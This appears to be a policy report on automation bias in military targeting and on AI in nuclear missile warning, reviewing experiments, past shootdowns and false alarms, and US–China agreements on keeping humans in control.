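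Palantir has changed Maven so that it reviews the underlying intelligence again before recommending a target, according to a Bloomberg report that Keating cites. The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike* (2026) reports that Central Command has tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence. These changes should help with stale records. But Central Command's databases had already displayed warnings that information was out of date, and commanders went ahead. Better warnings will prevent a similar strike only if someone has to resolve them before the attack and a commander in a hurry cannot click past them.

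## Experiments on people who act on machine identifications

Navy investigators criticised the crew of the USS Gettysburg in 2024 for relying too heavily on their ship's technology. In 1988 the crew of the Vincennes made nearly the opposite mistake when they shot down an airliner whose altitude and speed their computer had measured correctly. Investigators start work only after something has gone wrong, so they rarely learn how often other crews handled a machine's output well. Experimenters, however, can give hundreds of people the same advice, make some of it wrong, and count how many follow it.

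They look for automation bias and for its opposite, algorithm aversion, which makes people reject correct output.

### Cadets, civilians and unidentified aircraft

In May 2025 Lauren Kahn, Michael Horowitz and Laura Resnick Samotin tested 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. *What is Human in Judgment?* compares the cadets with 702 members of the public from nine countries, all aged 25 or under with some university education.

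Participants saw pictures of aircraft and had to decide whether each belonged to their own country or to an enemy. They could tell from the taper of the wings and the shapes of the wing tips and tail. After five untimed practice rounds with feedback, they did ten rounds with a time limit of 10 or 7 seconds. In the five harder rounds, one of the three features could be completely hidden.

After giving an answer, participants usually received a recommendation from an AI algorithm or a human analyst. They read that this adviser had either been extensively tested and trained or was still being tested. The researchers decided at random whether the advice was right. Participants could then keep or change their answer. In about one round in nine, they received no advice and could not change their answer.

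| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Changed their answer after advice from a well-tested adviser | 8.5% | 11.7% |
| Changed their answer after advice from a poorly tested adviser | 4.6% | 11.4% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong (easier rounds, adjusted) | 8.3% | 18.2% |

The last row gives the main result, adjusted for age, sex, practice scores, AI background and trust in AI. The cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the public did. The gap is probably real, although it rests on only 20 mistakes by cadets.

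The gap may be larger than it looks. With only two possible answers, wrong advice can mislead only someone whose first answer was right. The public scored barely better than chance in practice, so they probably had fewer correct answers to give up, yet they gave up more.

The cadets also changed their answers almost twice as often for a well-tested adviser as for a poorly tested one, which is what a commander would want. The young civilians hardly distinguished between the two. Both groups responded to the AI much as they did to the human analyst, so the experiment may have measured deference to advice in general more than to machines.

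The researchers also report that algorithm aversion was common in both groups, at 44% of rounds for cadets and 45% for the public. These figures are hard to interpret because they appear to be shares of all the easier rounds with AI advice, and the AI was right in only about half of those. If so, nearly everyone who received correct advice counted as averse, including people who had already answered correctly and had nothing to change. The researchers acknowledge that their measure cannot separate distrust of the system from confidence in one's own first answer.

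The researchers suggest that West Point's training explains the cadets' better results. The academy teaches every cadet about AI, and the cadets were more sceptical than the public that AI is more accurate than people. But the researchers did not randomly assign people to West Point, which selects its students. In their statistical model, AI background did not predict who would follow wrong advice. Something else about the cadets may matter more, such as their habits under time pressure or how seriously they took a military task.

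The public sample came from an earlier study by Horowitz and Kahn, *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023). In 2022 they gave the same task to 9,000 adults in the United States, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden, the United Kingdom, China and Russia. The Chinese and Russian participants all lived in cities. The "curve" in the title describes how reliance on AI changes with knowledge of it. People who know almost nothing about AI tend to reject its advice, people who know a little tend to trust it too much, and people with more experience judge it better.

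If this pattern holds for soldiers, a short introductory course on AI could make them worse at using it. The upper end of the curve is less certain, because only 25 of the 9,000 participants answered both of the study's factual questions about AI correctly. 14% of the cadets studied three years later did.

Surveys of military attitudes are weak evidence about behaviour, though their results are reassuring. *What is Human in Judgment?* summarises work from 2024 and 2025 by Paul Lushenko and Robert Sparrow, who found that military respondents trusted AI in principle but were conservative about how to use and supervise it. The officers who approved outdated targets in Iran would probably also have said that they favoured careful oversight.

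### New displays for the captain

After the Vincennes shot down the airliner, the US Navy began its own research programme, Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS). It brought experienced officers into a simulated combat information centre.

The researchers wanted to keep captains from firing on harmless aircraft and from failing to act against hostile ones. *Principles For Aiding Complex Military Decision Making* (Hutchins, Morrison and Kelly, 1996) compares the Vincennes with the USS Stark, whose captain decided in 1987 that an approaching aircraft was no threat. It was an Iraqi jet, and its attack killed dozens of his crew. A display that only made captains slower to fire might have saved the airliner, but it would not have helped the Stark.

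Hutchins and colleagues also explain why even correct data can leave a captain unsure. A full assessment uses about twelve pieces of information, few of which are conclusive on their own. Officers generally treat an aircraft above 20,000 feet as harmless and one below 10,000 feet as a possible threat, but many aircraft fly in between. The Iranian airliner was at 12,950 feet when the missiles were launched. A low aircraft that slows down might be landing, or its pilot might be trying to aim better. Changes in the readings are often more informative than any single reading.

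The first tests used the Navy's existing displays. Morrison, Kelly and colleagues (1996), in *Tactical decision making under stress (TADMUS) decision support system*, list the mistakes that experienced officers made:

- They confused track numbers, remembering 7033 as 7003, for example.
- They remembered a climbing aircraft as descending.
- They attached past events to the wrong track.
- They kept their first view of a threat whatever new information arrived.

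These mistakes are close to the ones that investigators and the captain described on the Vincennes. The officers in the simulator made them without being under fire, which makes it less likely that the cruiser's crew was unusually incompetent or that only mortal danger produces such errors.

The researchers then built a prototype to show the same data in a better form. One panel drew an aircraft's height and distance over time, so that an officer could see a climb or a dive at a glance. Another listed the evidence for and against the current assessment, along with the assumptions behind it. If an officer thought an aircraft was a threat, for example, the list might include the assumption that it was armed. The designers avoided filtering or heavily processing the data, to leave as much of the decision as possible to the officers.

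Eight expert teams, each built around a captain and a tactical action officer, tested an early prototype. Each team played four peacekeeping scenarios with many ambiguous contacts, two with the prototype and two without it, in an order that varied between teams.

With the prototype, the teams identified significantly more of the important contacts early and midway through a scenario, but not towards the end, when those contacts may have been obvious anyway. They were also more likely to take timely defensive action against imminent threats. They spent less time passing basic data to each other by voice and needed less clarification about speed, height and identity. Observers found them looking at the new display about two-thirds of the time, although they had only just learned to use it.

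The officers rated the list of evidence highly as a way to avoid misjudging or firing on neutral aircraft. Morrison and colleagues do not report whether the teams made fewer of these mistakes, and nobody else published a count. This trial comes closest to testing whether a better display would have saved Iran Air 655, but without that count it does not answer the question.

The missing count matters because more defensive action could have two explanations. The display may have helped officers tell threats from harmless aircraft, or it may have made them readier to act against everything. Only the first would have helped the airliner. The teams did not warn more aircraft or point more fire-control radars at them, which is some evidence against a general rise in aggression. They also recognised important contacts earlier, which suggests better judgement. But eight teams are a small sample,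 and the people who tested the display had also designed it.

Johnston, Paris and Smith's *Toward Assessing the Impact of TADMUS Decision Support System and Training* sets out plans for a last phase of Navy research that would combine displays with team training.

### When the advice is wrong

The TADMUS prototype mostly gave officers evidence to weigh. Many AI systems also offer a conclusion, and an experiment with nurses suggests that people may then stop weighing the evidence.

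Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025) describes a test of 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses. Each participant reviewed ten patients remotely and rated from 0 to 10 how worried they were that each patient would soon need emergency care. They saw vital signs and laboratory results for every patient, and in some cases they also saw an AI prediction, AI notes pointing out relevant data, or both. The engineers, Dane Morey, Mike Rayo and David Woods, included cases in which the AI was right, mediocre or badly wrong.

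Accurate predictions improved performance by 50 to 60%. Performance fell by more than 100% when the prediction was most wrong, so participants in those cases were presumably more worried about stable patients than about those in danger.

The notes sometimes pointed to data that contradicted the prediction, so they could have warned participants, but they made very little difference. The prediction appeared as a solid red bar, and Rayo said it "swept everything else away". This should worry designers who hope that an explanation beside a machine's prediction will lead people to check it. A commander who sees "hostile, 94%" might pay just as little attention to a note underneath showing that the aircraft is climbing.

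Most participants were students, and a nurse who worries too much about a stable patient does far less harm than a captain who fires at an airliner. The experiment still has an advantage over the others because the engineers varied how wrong the machine was. If correct advice improves performance by 55% and badly wrong advice lowers it by 100%, a rough calculation suggests the AI must be right about 65% of the time to do no harm on average. Performance can also improve on average even when rare errors kill people.

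People are not good at noticing when a machine has fallen below such a threshold. According to *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, they may keep depending on an automated aid after its reliability drops below about 75%, even if they would do better to ignore it. In the West Point experiment, an extreme example, nobody told the participants that the AI was right only half the time. Its advice was therefore worthless to anyone who could not check it.

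Making the machine more accurate does not remove the problem, because people have little reason to check a machine they have seen succeed many times. *What is Human in Judgment?* cites a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, who found that people made more automation-bias errors with an aid that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied.

A more accurate machine can be safer overall even if its users accept a larger share of its errors. Suppose one system is wrong 10% of the time and its users accept 8% of its errors, while another is wrong 1% of the time and its users accept half of its errors. The first misleads its users in 0.8% of cases and the second in 0.5%, a much smaller difference than the tenfold gap in their error rates.

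In August 2025 the US Air Force tested AI at the speed of a real air battle in DASH 2, a two-week experiment in Las Vegas in which military operators worked with AI tools. The tools produced recommendations in less than 10 seconds and generated 30 times as many options as teams without AI, according to Shephard Media's *US Air Force DASH 2 experiment compares AI and human judgement*. ExecutiveGov reports that AI from two partners offered more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems within an hour, with accuracy similar to people's. One algorithm's recommendations were valid only 70% of the time, though a single adjustment would have raised this to 90%.

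That is about 300 solutions for each problem, far more than anyone could check. The U.S. Department of War says the evaluation examined whether the tools helped operators decide more effectively, but the figures above mainly describe the machines' speed and output. The share of invalid recommendations that operators rejected would be more useful for preventing a mistaken shot.

### Patriot crews in 2003

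Experiments cannot reproduce the fear of an incoming missile, so the best evidence on automation bias in battle comes from the U.S. Army's Patriot batteries during the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

On 23 March, a Patriot crew near the Kuwait-Iraq border shot down a British Tornado jet that was returning to base, killing both airmen. The system had classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars. The crew therefore thought their own battery was the target, and they had about a minute to decide. A British inquiry found that the Tornado's IFF had probably failed, and that the system would probably have reclassified the jet if the crew had waited, because its flight path was changing.

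Soon afterwards, a Patriot battery's radar seemed to be tracking an American F-16. The pilot mistook the battery for an enemy missile system and fired at the radar, but nobody died. On 2 April another Patriot unit shot down a US Navy F/A-18 over Iraq, killing the pilot, after its system misclassified the jet as a ballistic missile.

The Iraqi air force hardly flew in that war, so almost every aircraft that a Patriot battery detected was friendly. Because so few of these aircraft were hostile, some false alarms were likely.

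The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance in 2005. According to Kahn and colleagues, it attributed the incidents to human and machine failures, and found that the system's operating philosophy, procedures, displays and software did not suit the mission. The Army preferred the automatic mode because it was faster, and its guidance correctly emphasized that crews had very little time to engage a ballistic missile. But crews had learned a bias towards "reacting quickly, engaging early, and trusting the system without question", and they applied it to aircraft as well.

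### Two services, similar machines

Kahn and colleagues compare these crews with those of the Navy's Aegis ships. The two systems have similar automatic modes, but the services trained people to use them differently. On an Aegis ship, several qualified sailors help identify a track, and they can do so manually even when the system is in an automatic mode. The Navy's 1991 training manual, with its warning about faulty IFF, put the responsibility on the crew.

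Both approaches failed. The Army's crews accepted false labels, while the Vincennes' crew disregarded correct data. Kahn and colleagues conclude that an organisation can build automation bias into its rules and training, and that preferring human judgement does not guarantee safety.

The comparison supports that conclusion, but it cannot show which service had the better policy. It covers a handful of accidents 15 years apart and does not count the occasions when crews on either system correctly held their fire. A Patriot crew facing a ballistic missile also has less time to identify an aircraft than most ships have. And the Vincennes is a less clear case of distrust than it appears, because the crew overlooked correct data more than they rejected a correct identification. Kahn and colleagues write that Aegis had identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew had to work that out themselves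 from the civilian transponder code and the climb that Aegis had recorded.

The report came out in November 2024, a month before the Gettysburg fired on friendly jets. The ship's crew belonged to the service supposedly biased towards human judgement, but an old training manual evidently did not keep its members from relying too much on technology.

### Too much trust and too little

Over-trust and under-trust can each cause both false alarms and missed threats, depending on what the machine gets wrong. A crew that trusts the machine too much will fire at a friendly jet labelled hostile, but will also ignore a missile labelled friendly. A crew that trusts it too little will avoid some of those mistakes but make others by rejecting correct labels.

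Suppose 1,000 aircraft approach a ship and 100 of them are hostile. The machine correctly identifies 95% of the hostile aircraft and 95% of the rest. The crew, working without the machine, correctly identifies 80% of each group, and its mistakes are independent of the machine's.

| How the crew decides | Friendly aircraft fired on, of 900 | Hostile aircraft missed, of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Always follows the machine | 45 | 5 |
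| Always ignores the machine | 180 | 20 |
| Fires only if crew and machine both judge it hostile | 9 | 24 |
| Fires if either judges it hostile | 216 | 1 |

Ignoring the machine is worse than obeying it on both counts, because in this example the machine is better at the task.

The third row shows what most people hope a human in the loop will achieve. An independent check by a much less accurate crew cuts mistaken shots from 45 to 9 but adds 19 missed threats, which may be acceptable on a peacetime patrol but not during a missile attack. Automation bias removes the benefit. If the crew members look at the machine's label first and then find reasons to agree with it, they get the results in the first row while believing they are getting those in the third.

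Participants in the West Point experiment had to answer before they received any advice, which probably protected them. On a warship the label usually appears on the screen with the track, so nobody forms an independent view first. A navy could ask one operator to judge the raw data without seeing the label, although this would take time and another trained person.

### Simulators and real battles

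The percentages from these experiments are not a reliable guide to how often a crew will make a mistake. The cadets risked nothing, worked alone and had no reason to expect an attack. The crews of the Vincennes and the Gettysburg interpreted weak evidence differently because they expected an attack. The experiment also could not detect errors of omission, such as missing an attacker that a machine labels as friendly or never flags, and these are a large part of the problem.

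Real danger could change the results in either direction. People might check more carefully because lives depend on it, or they might accept the first answer available. The Patriot cases suggest the second, but investigators examined only crews who fired by mistake.

Automation bias can occur without time pressure, so giving people more time helps only if they use it to look at the evidence. Kahn and colleagues describe how the British Post Office relied on a faulty accounting system while 736 of its branch managers faced wrongful prosecution for theft. Officials had years to question whether so many managers were likely to have stolen money. The analyst whose chatbot misread a Chinese ship's cargo was not facing an incoming missile either.

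Some findings seem likely to carry over to combat, because they appear in very different settings. The student nurses gave a prominent verdict more weight than contrary data, and the Vincennes crew did much the same with a false "F-14" label. Officers in a quiet simulator confused climbing aircraft with descending ones, and a crew under fire is unlikely to do better. The cadets' advantage over civilians is less certain to carry over, because nobody has tested whether it holds when cadets are tired, surrounded by noise and serving under a superior who has already made up his mind.

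A navy could answer much of this with equipment it already has. It could put full crews in a simulator for a long watch, mix airliners and friendly jets with a few real attackers, and let the IFF fail as often as it did on the Gettysburg. Half the crews would use an AI aid that sometimes gave wrong identifications with high confidence. The researchers would need to publish how many attackers each crew missed and how many neutral and friendly aircraft it shot down.

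## AI in nuclear missile warning

No country has ever launched a nuclear missile attack, so there are no recordings of one for testing an AI warning system, whereas a navy can test an AI aid on recordings of real airliners, jets and cruise missiles. The American armed forces still want AI to help them recognise a nuclear missile attack, and some analysts hope it will also prevent false alarms like those of the Cold War.

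### What computers do now and what the Pentagon wants to add

Three military commands share the job of missile warning for the United States. Admiral Richard Correll described their duties in *Advance Policy Questions for Vice Admiral Richard A. Correll, USN*, his written answers to the Senate Armed Services Committee before he became head of Strategic Command. NORAD warns of attacks on North America, Space Command manages the sensors, and Strategic Command assesses missile threats. Strategic Command is also responsible for nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), the network that carries warnings to leaders and orders to the nuclear forces.

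*Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes current American missile warning systems as semi-automated. They detect and track possible launches, and people decide what the results mean.

Correll told a Strategic Command symposium in August 2026 that the United States is modernising NC3 and adding AI while it replaces its nuclear bombers, submarines and land-based missiles (Salem, *STRATCOM*). At another conference, he called for combining data from space sensors and intelligence sources to detect threats better. He said AI could flag signs of change long before an analyst would, but would not replace people in key decisions. He also admitted that the military was "not where we need to be yet" in putting new technology to use (GovCIO Media, *Stratcom Commander*).

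The most detailed public plan is only a request for proposals from the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, with responses due by 24 September 2026 (Peck, 2026, *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats*). The unit wants software that combines radar, satellite images, live video and classified reports into one picture of space and missile threats. The software should produce results within five seconds of receiving data, and preferably within two. It would attach a confidence score to each alert and could send the alert to an analyst, to a person who supervises the system, or straight into "automated workflows". Peck does not mention a role for the software in nuclear launch decisions.

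The Senate had earlier tried to speed up a similar AI platform for missile defence through the fiscal 2026 defence act, but Congress dropped the provision from the final law, according to GovWin's *Which AI Provisions Made it into the Final FY 2026 NDAA?*. The fiscal 2025 act had already allowed AI in early warning while keeping human judgement over the use of nuclear weapons. In *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA*, Encode, an advocacy group that helped to develop the 2025 provision, calls it the first American policy on AI in nuclear command, control and communications (NC3).

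Military leaders also want AI to speed up decisions in Golden Dome, the planned American missile shield, according to Aviation Week's *Golden Dome Czar Sees AI Role To Speed Up Decision-Making* (2026). A missile shield can tolerate more false alarms than a nuclear warning system, because firing an interceptor at nothing wastes money, while launching a nuclear missile in response to a false alarm could start a war. But the two systems may share software, because Correll wrote that his command and Space Command were working together on Golden Dome's requirements, including those for threat warning and attack assessment. If they do, developers who adjust a model to suit the interceptors could also change the warnings that reach the president.

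### What is known of Russia and China

Neither Russia nor China seems to have published a comparable plan for AI in missile warning. Russia inherited the best-known automated nuclear system, Perimeter or "Dead Hand", which the Soviet Union built to pass on a launch order if an attack had destroyed its leadership. The commander of Russia's missile forces said in 2011 that it was still in service. Perimeter is meant to guarantee retaliation and does not depend on modern AI, so it is poor evidence of how Russia would process a warning.

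China used to rely on surviving an attack and then retaliating. The Pentagon's annual reports on China's forces describe a shift towards launching missiles on warning. President Vladimir Putin said in 2019 that Russia was helping China to build a warning system. If China completes this shift, it would depend on fairly new equipment, as the Soviet Union did in 1983.

*A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019) argues that most nuclear states will hold back from further automation, except perhaps to help operators rule out false alarms. It adds that a state that fears losing its ability to retaliate may automate more to deter an attacker. Golden Dome could push Russia and China in that direction, since a shield that stops most of the missiles they have left after a first strike would make retaliation less certain.

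### What AI could improve

In 2024 the American company Northrop Grumman was developing machine-learning software to reduce false missile tracks for the US Space Force. According to Agahi, the software uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to estimate whether the object is likely to be a missile. Other software could compare a heat source with the infrared signatures of known missiles, or look for unusual readings that suggest a broken sensor. These uses are sensible because the warning system has to filter out many harmless events.

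A more accurate warning system would also miss fewer real attacks. *Out of the Loop Again* (2025) notes that a missed attack makes a first strike more likely to succeed. A government that trusts its system to catch a real attack has less reason to treat every doubtful signal as an attack.

AI might also give leaders more time. In November 1979 the officers took almost six minutes to agree that the alarm was false. If software helped them to reach an equally good judgement in one minute, a president facing a real attack would gain almost five minutes. Most of that time would have to come from faster assessment by the officers, because the computers had displayed the false attack at once and a quicker display would save only a few seconds.

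### No real attack to learn from

Developers of AI warning systems have plenty of data on harmless events. They also have plenty on real launches, because countries test missiles and Iran has fired many in war. They have no data on a nuclear missile attack, so they must simulate one. The simulation reflects what its designers expect an enemy to do, but an enemy planning a surprise attack will try to do something they don't expect.

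This makes the confidence scores in the Pentagon's request hard to interpret. A score of 99% should mean that 99 out of 100 such alerts are real, but nobody can check this if no such alert has ever been real. Suppose developers train a model on equal numbers of simulated attacks and harmless events, and it gives a signal a score of 99%. An attack is then 99 times as likely as a harmless event to produce that signal. If only one event in a million is an attack, the chance that the signal comes from an attack is about 1 in 10,000. Developers can correct the score for the base rate of attacks, but they would have to guess that rate, which also changes in a crisis.

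Operating a missile warning system can show how often it gives false warnings, but only slowly. If it runs for T years without one, the true rate is, with 95% confidence, below about 3 ÷ T a year. After 18 months without a false warning, the true rate could still be as high as two a year. Showing that false warnings come less than once a century would take 300 years without one. Replaying old sensor recordings helps, but replaying 50 years of them without a false warning would only lower the limit to about one every 17 years. That assumes the old sensors resemble the new ones, and the replay would not include faults in the computers that carry the warnings.

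Combining the sensors' data in one model can also weaken dual phenomenology, which works because satellite and radar readings can contradict each other. A model that has learned that radar echoes usually follow satellite detections may accept a faint echo in the expected place that it would otherwise have dismissed as noise. If the satellite detection was false, officers would see two confirmations even though the satellite's error had helped to produce the second. A warning centre can avoid this by processing each sensor's data separately and showing officers those results before the combined one, but this would use up some of the time the model was supposed to save.

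Enemies might also interfere with the data. Correll says the main threats he faces include attempts to compromise the hardware and software that American decisions rely on.

### Four Cold War and post-Cold War alarms

The known false alarms are a rough test of a fusion model, which combines data from all the sensors. The results depend mostly on which data the model receives.

| Alarm | Would a fusion model have caught it? | What the answer assumes |
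|---|---|---|
| Test data on a live display, November 1979 | Yes, within seconds | The sensors feed the model directly and the test data cannot enter it |
| Faulty chip, June 1980 | Not at NORAD, but probably at the other command posts | Each post has its own model and its own sensor data |
| Sunlight on clouds, September 1983 | Probably not that night, but probably some years later | The developers have recordings of similar reflections |
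| Norwegian research rocket, January 1995 | Only if it had Norway's notice | Someone has entered the notice in the system |

In November 1979, warning displays showed a huge Soviet attack while the satellites and radars detected nothing. A model connected directly to the sensors would have detected the contradiction at once. Officers at Strategic Air Command (SAC) and the Pentagon noticed it within a minute, so the model's main benefit would have been to help everyone else agree sooner that the warning was false.

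The model would have failed badly if the test data had entered the system before reaching it, because the data would have looked like a large, consistent attack. Since its developers would have trained it on simulated attacks, this one might have matched its training data better than a real attack would, and received a very high confidence score. Developers also need a way to feed simulated attacks into a warning system to test it, and a connection of that kind probably let the false attack through in 1979.

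The chip that failed in June 1980 was in the equipment that sent NORAD's messages to the other command posts. Even a perfect AI model inside NORAD would have reported no attack, as NORAD's own screen did, while SAC's screen would still have shown 2,020 missiles. Software that looks for broken sensors would not have helped, because the sensors were working. A separate model at SAC could have compared the messages with SAC's direct satellite data and would probably have rejected them. NORAD instead added error-checking codes to its messages, which was a cheaper and more predictable solution.

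In 1980, SAC's officers could telephone NORAD and ask whether it had detected a launch. *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* points out that such a call might not settle the question if an AI model had produced the display and NORAD's own officers did not know how the model had produced it.

AI ought to be good at distinguishing reflected sunlight from a missile launch. A rocket's glow changes as the missile climbs and its motors burn out, while a reflection depends on the positions of the sun, the satellite and the clouds. A computer can calculate the first two in advance. With a few years of recordings, a model would very likely have learned the difference.

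In September 1983, however, the Soviet satellites were new and may never have recorded such a reflection, so developers would probably have had no example to train the model on. The existing computer gave the warning its highest reliability rating, and an AI model might have done the same. A model that flagged the signal as unlike its training data could have done better, but developers find it hard to make models do this reliably.

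Stanislav Petrov doubted the warning partly because it showed only five missiles. Chatham House accepts that programmers could design a warning system to consider the number of missiles, but doubts that they could foresee every possible situation or ensure that the system works in conditions it was not trained for. A rule to dismiss warnings of small attacks would also be dangerous if an enemy learned of it.

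In 1995 Russian radars correctly detected a rocket, but its purpose was unclear. A model that compared it with known types might well have identified the Trident missile as the closest match. Once the motors had burned out, software could have calculated where the rocket would fall, but this requires only ordinary physics, and Russia's computers could presumably already do it. The calculation also would not have ruled out a high-altitude explosion meant to blind the radars.

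Norway's letter announcing the launch was the most useful evidence. A program that searched official notices could have matched the letter to the rocket in seconds if someone had put it where the program could find it. In 2026, the analyst's note about the school in Minab did not reach American commanders because nobody had put it where a program could find it.

### What leaders would do with the extra time

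Some analysts think AI is most useful for studying how a war might escalate. Peters (2026), in *AI in the nuclear fight?*, argues that it could help people "understand escalation pathways", but that responsible governments cannot let a computer decide to use nuclear weapons. Correll also wants to use AI in wargames and to model missions.

Staff could do much of this work in peacetime, when they have time to question the results. For example, software might search a plan for a conventional war and identify air strikes that would also blind an opponent's missile-warning radars. That would address Barry Posen's old worry that ordinary military operations could look like the start of a nuclear attack. But no war between two nuclear powers has ended in a nuclear exchange, so a model would lack data and its forecasts would rest on its designers' assumptions about how leaders behave. Agahi makes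 the related point that AI may detect a launch well but lack the political and military context to judge whether it is a threat.

A few strategists have suggested automating nuclear retaliation. Lowther and McGiffin, whom *Out of the Loop Again* quotes, wrote in 2019 that the United States might need "an automated strategic response system based on artificial intelligence". They feared that a first strike could disable its command network before leaders could retaliate. Their proposal might deter such a strike, but it would also remove the human checks that caught the false alarms of 1979 and 1980.

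Isabelle Williams warns in the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* that AI could reduce the time people have to think before deciding, until they have to rely on it to keep up. Human control might not mean much then, even if people still make the final decision.

Whether she or the optimists are right depends on what governments do with the minutes AI saves. Suppose a president has ten minutes to decide and officers need six to assess the warning, which leaves four for thought. If AI cuts the assessment to one minute, the president has nine. But if planners respond by requiring a decision within five minutes, the president is back to four and now also depends on the software. Planners may feel pressure to shorten the deadline as rivals deploy faster or less predictable weapons, such as the hypersonic glide vehicles that Correll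 mentions.

Williams calls for every country with nuclear weapons to conduct fail-safe reviews, which are regular, independent examinations of whether nuclear systems are safe from accidental, inadvertent or unauthorised use. She argues that AI undermines assumptions behind earlier safety reviews, for example that a system behaves largely as its designers intended and that engineers can test it adequately. She also worries that nuclear officers and the people who build advanced AI rarely understand each other's work.

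A useful review would cover much more than the launch decision. Reviewers could check whether each command post still receives sensor data that has not passed through a shared model, and whether officers can reject a high-confidence alert without breaking their instructions. They could also test how the system responds to test data, corrupted messages and unfamiliar rockets. Companies update AI models often, so reviewers would have to repeat the tests after each important change. Secrecy is a harder problem, because although a government can make its own system safer this way, it can hardly show a rival the results without revealing the system's weaknesses.

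### What the United States and China have agreed

In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed that people should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. They also called for care in developing military AI. Their statement was political and did not legally bind either country or set up inspections.

The statement covers the decision to use a nuclear weapon, so a system that launched one without a human decision would plainly go against it. But the statement sets no limits on AI that detects a launch, judges whether it is an attack, or recommends a response. It also does not define human control, so giving a president two minutes to approve an AI system's recommendation would arguably satisfy it. A system that automatically ordered bomber crews to start their engines would arguably satisfy it too, because an alert is not the use of a weapon, although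 a rival might see the alert as preparation for an attack.

None of the four old alarms would have broken the agreement, because people controlled the weapons throughout. The Biden administration's 2022 Nuclear Posture Review had already gone further, promising to keep a human in the loop for actions critical to informing and carrying out the president's decision. That wording can cover missile warning, though having a person only glance at an alert before passing it on might be enough to meet it.

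President Donald Trump and Xi reached a broader understanding in Shenzhen in November 2026. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that no major military operation should begin unless a human was involved, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This extends the principle to conventional weapons, but Bessent did not define "major". Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that a week later neither government had explained how the agreement would work.

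The United States and China had also agreed in September to set up a channel for AI-related incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Such communication could help more in a false alarm than a promise of human control would, because one side could ask the other about a suspicious launch or explain a mistake. It would work best before either side believed an attack had begun.

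Russia is not a party to either of these agreements. It joined the United States and China in a declaration at Shenzhen that promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, but the three governments set no date for the dialogue, according to Renshaw and Hunnicutt (2026), in *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*.

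## Whether faster AI processing makes these errors more or less likely

Even if countries keep humans in control, as the United States and China have promised, AI could make people either more or less likely to act on false information.

### Eight errors compared

| Case | What was wrong | Time available | Expectation of attack | Independent check | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missile alarm, November 1979 | Display: a simulated attack on live screens | about 6 minutes until officers agreed it was false | low | satellites and radars had detected nothing | no launch |
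| Missile alarm, June 1980 | Display: random numbers from a faulty part | 32 minutes until the conference ended | low | satellites and radars had detected nothing | no launch |
| Missile alarm, September 1983 | Interpretation: a computer took sunlight for missiles | 8 to 15 minutes | high among Soviet leaders | none in time | no launch |
| Iran Air 655, 1988 | Report: the crew misreported correct data | under 4 minutes | high, during a gunfight | another captain saw no threat but did not object | 290 killed |
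| PS752, 2020 | Data: a bearing wrong by about 105 degrees | 43 seconds | high, after false warnings of cruise missiles | the command centre did not answer | 176 killed |
| USS Gettysburg, 2024 | Data: friendly replies missing from the display | about a minute | high, after hours of real attacks | objections came late or went unheard | one jet lost, no deaths |
| Chinese ship, 2026 | Interpretation: a chatbot misidentified the cargo | enough to organise a boarding | none from the ship | officials went back to the original intelligence | boarding cancelled |
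| School in Minab, 2026 | Data: an outdated target record | weeks | not relevant to a planned strike | a correct note and database warnings, neither of which stopped the strike | about 157 killed |

The faults occurred at almost every stage, from radar alignment to the last spoken report, so no single improvement in processing would have prevented them all.

The harmless cases differ from the fatal ones mainly in whether someone made an independent check. In 1979 and 1980, and again with the Chinese ship, someone checked the alarming claim, before anyone took an irreversible step, against evidence that had not passed through the faulty computer or the chatbot. In the shootdowns and at Minab, the right answer also existed, but it reached the person deciding too late or too quietly, or not at all. The exception is Stanislav Petrov, who had no useful second source in 1983 and got the answer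 right because he distrusted new equipment and could wait.

The time available to decide matters less than one might expect, since the officers who planned the Minab strike had weeks and still made an error, while Petrov had minutes and correctly judged his alarm to be false. The crews in all three shootdowns expected an attack, but Soviet leaders also feared one in 1983, and the false alarm did not lead to a Soviet launch.

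These patterns come from a small group of unusual events, so it is impossible to say how often a missing check does no harm.

### What better processing would have changed in the shootdowns

The Vincennes had correct data, but it got lost between the consoles and the captain, so a faster computer would not have helped. Better software could have helped a great deal. Even a simple program that compared successive altitudes would have shown a steady climb. A more capable one could have matched the track to the delayed flight to Dubai and detected that the military reply came from a control box still set to receive signals from Bandar Abbas. Captain Rogers let the aircraft pass his 20-mile line because his ship had detected no fighter radar, so he was willing to wait when he had a reason. A clear "climbing, probably an airliner" on his screen might have persuaded him to wait longer.

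But the software would also have received the intelligence about Iranian F-14s and the standing instruction to label every track from Iran "unknown assumed enemy". A program that followed this instruction would have labeled all ten airliners scheduled to leave Bandar Abbas that day this way, more consistently than any crew. To prevent this, its designers would have had to let evidence that a track was an airliner override the instruction.

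With PS752 the data were false, and faster software would only have produced a false warning sooner. Software inside the missile vehicle could have flagged the climb, but it would have needed another radar's data to detect the misalignment. A program with a civilian radar feed could have detected that an airliner to the south-east was missing from the unit's display, while an unknown object at the same distance, speed and height had appeared to the west-south-west. Rotating one picture by 105 degrees would have made the two match. This simple geometry needs no AI, but it does need a working connection, and the operator could not get an answer from his own command centre. If the connection had worked, a short conversation might also have saved the aircraft.

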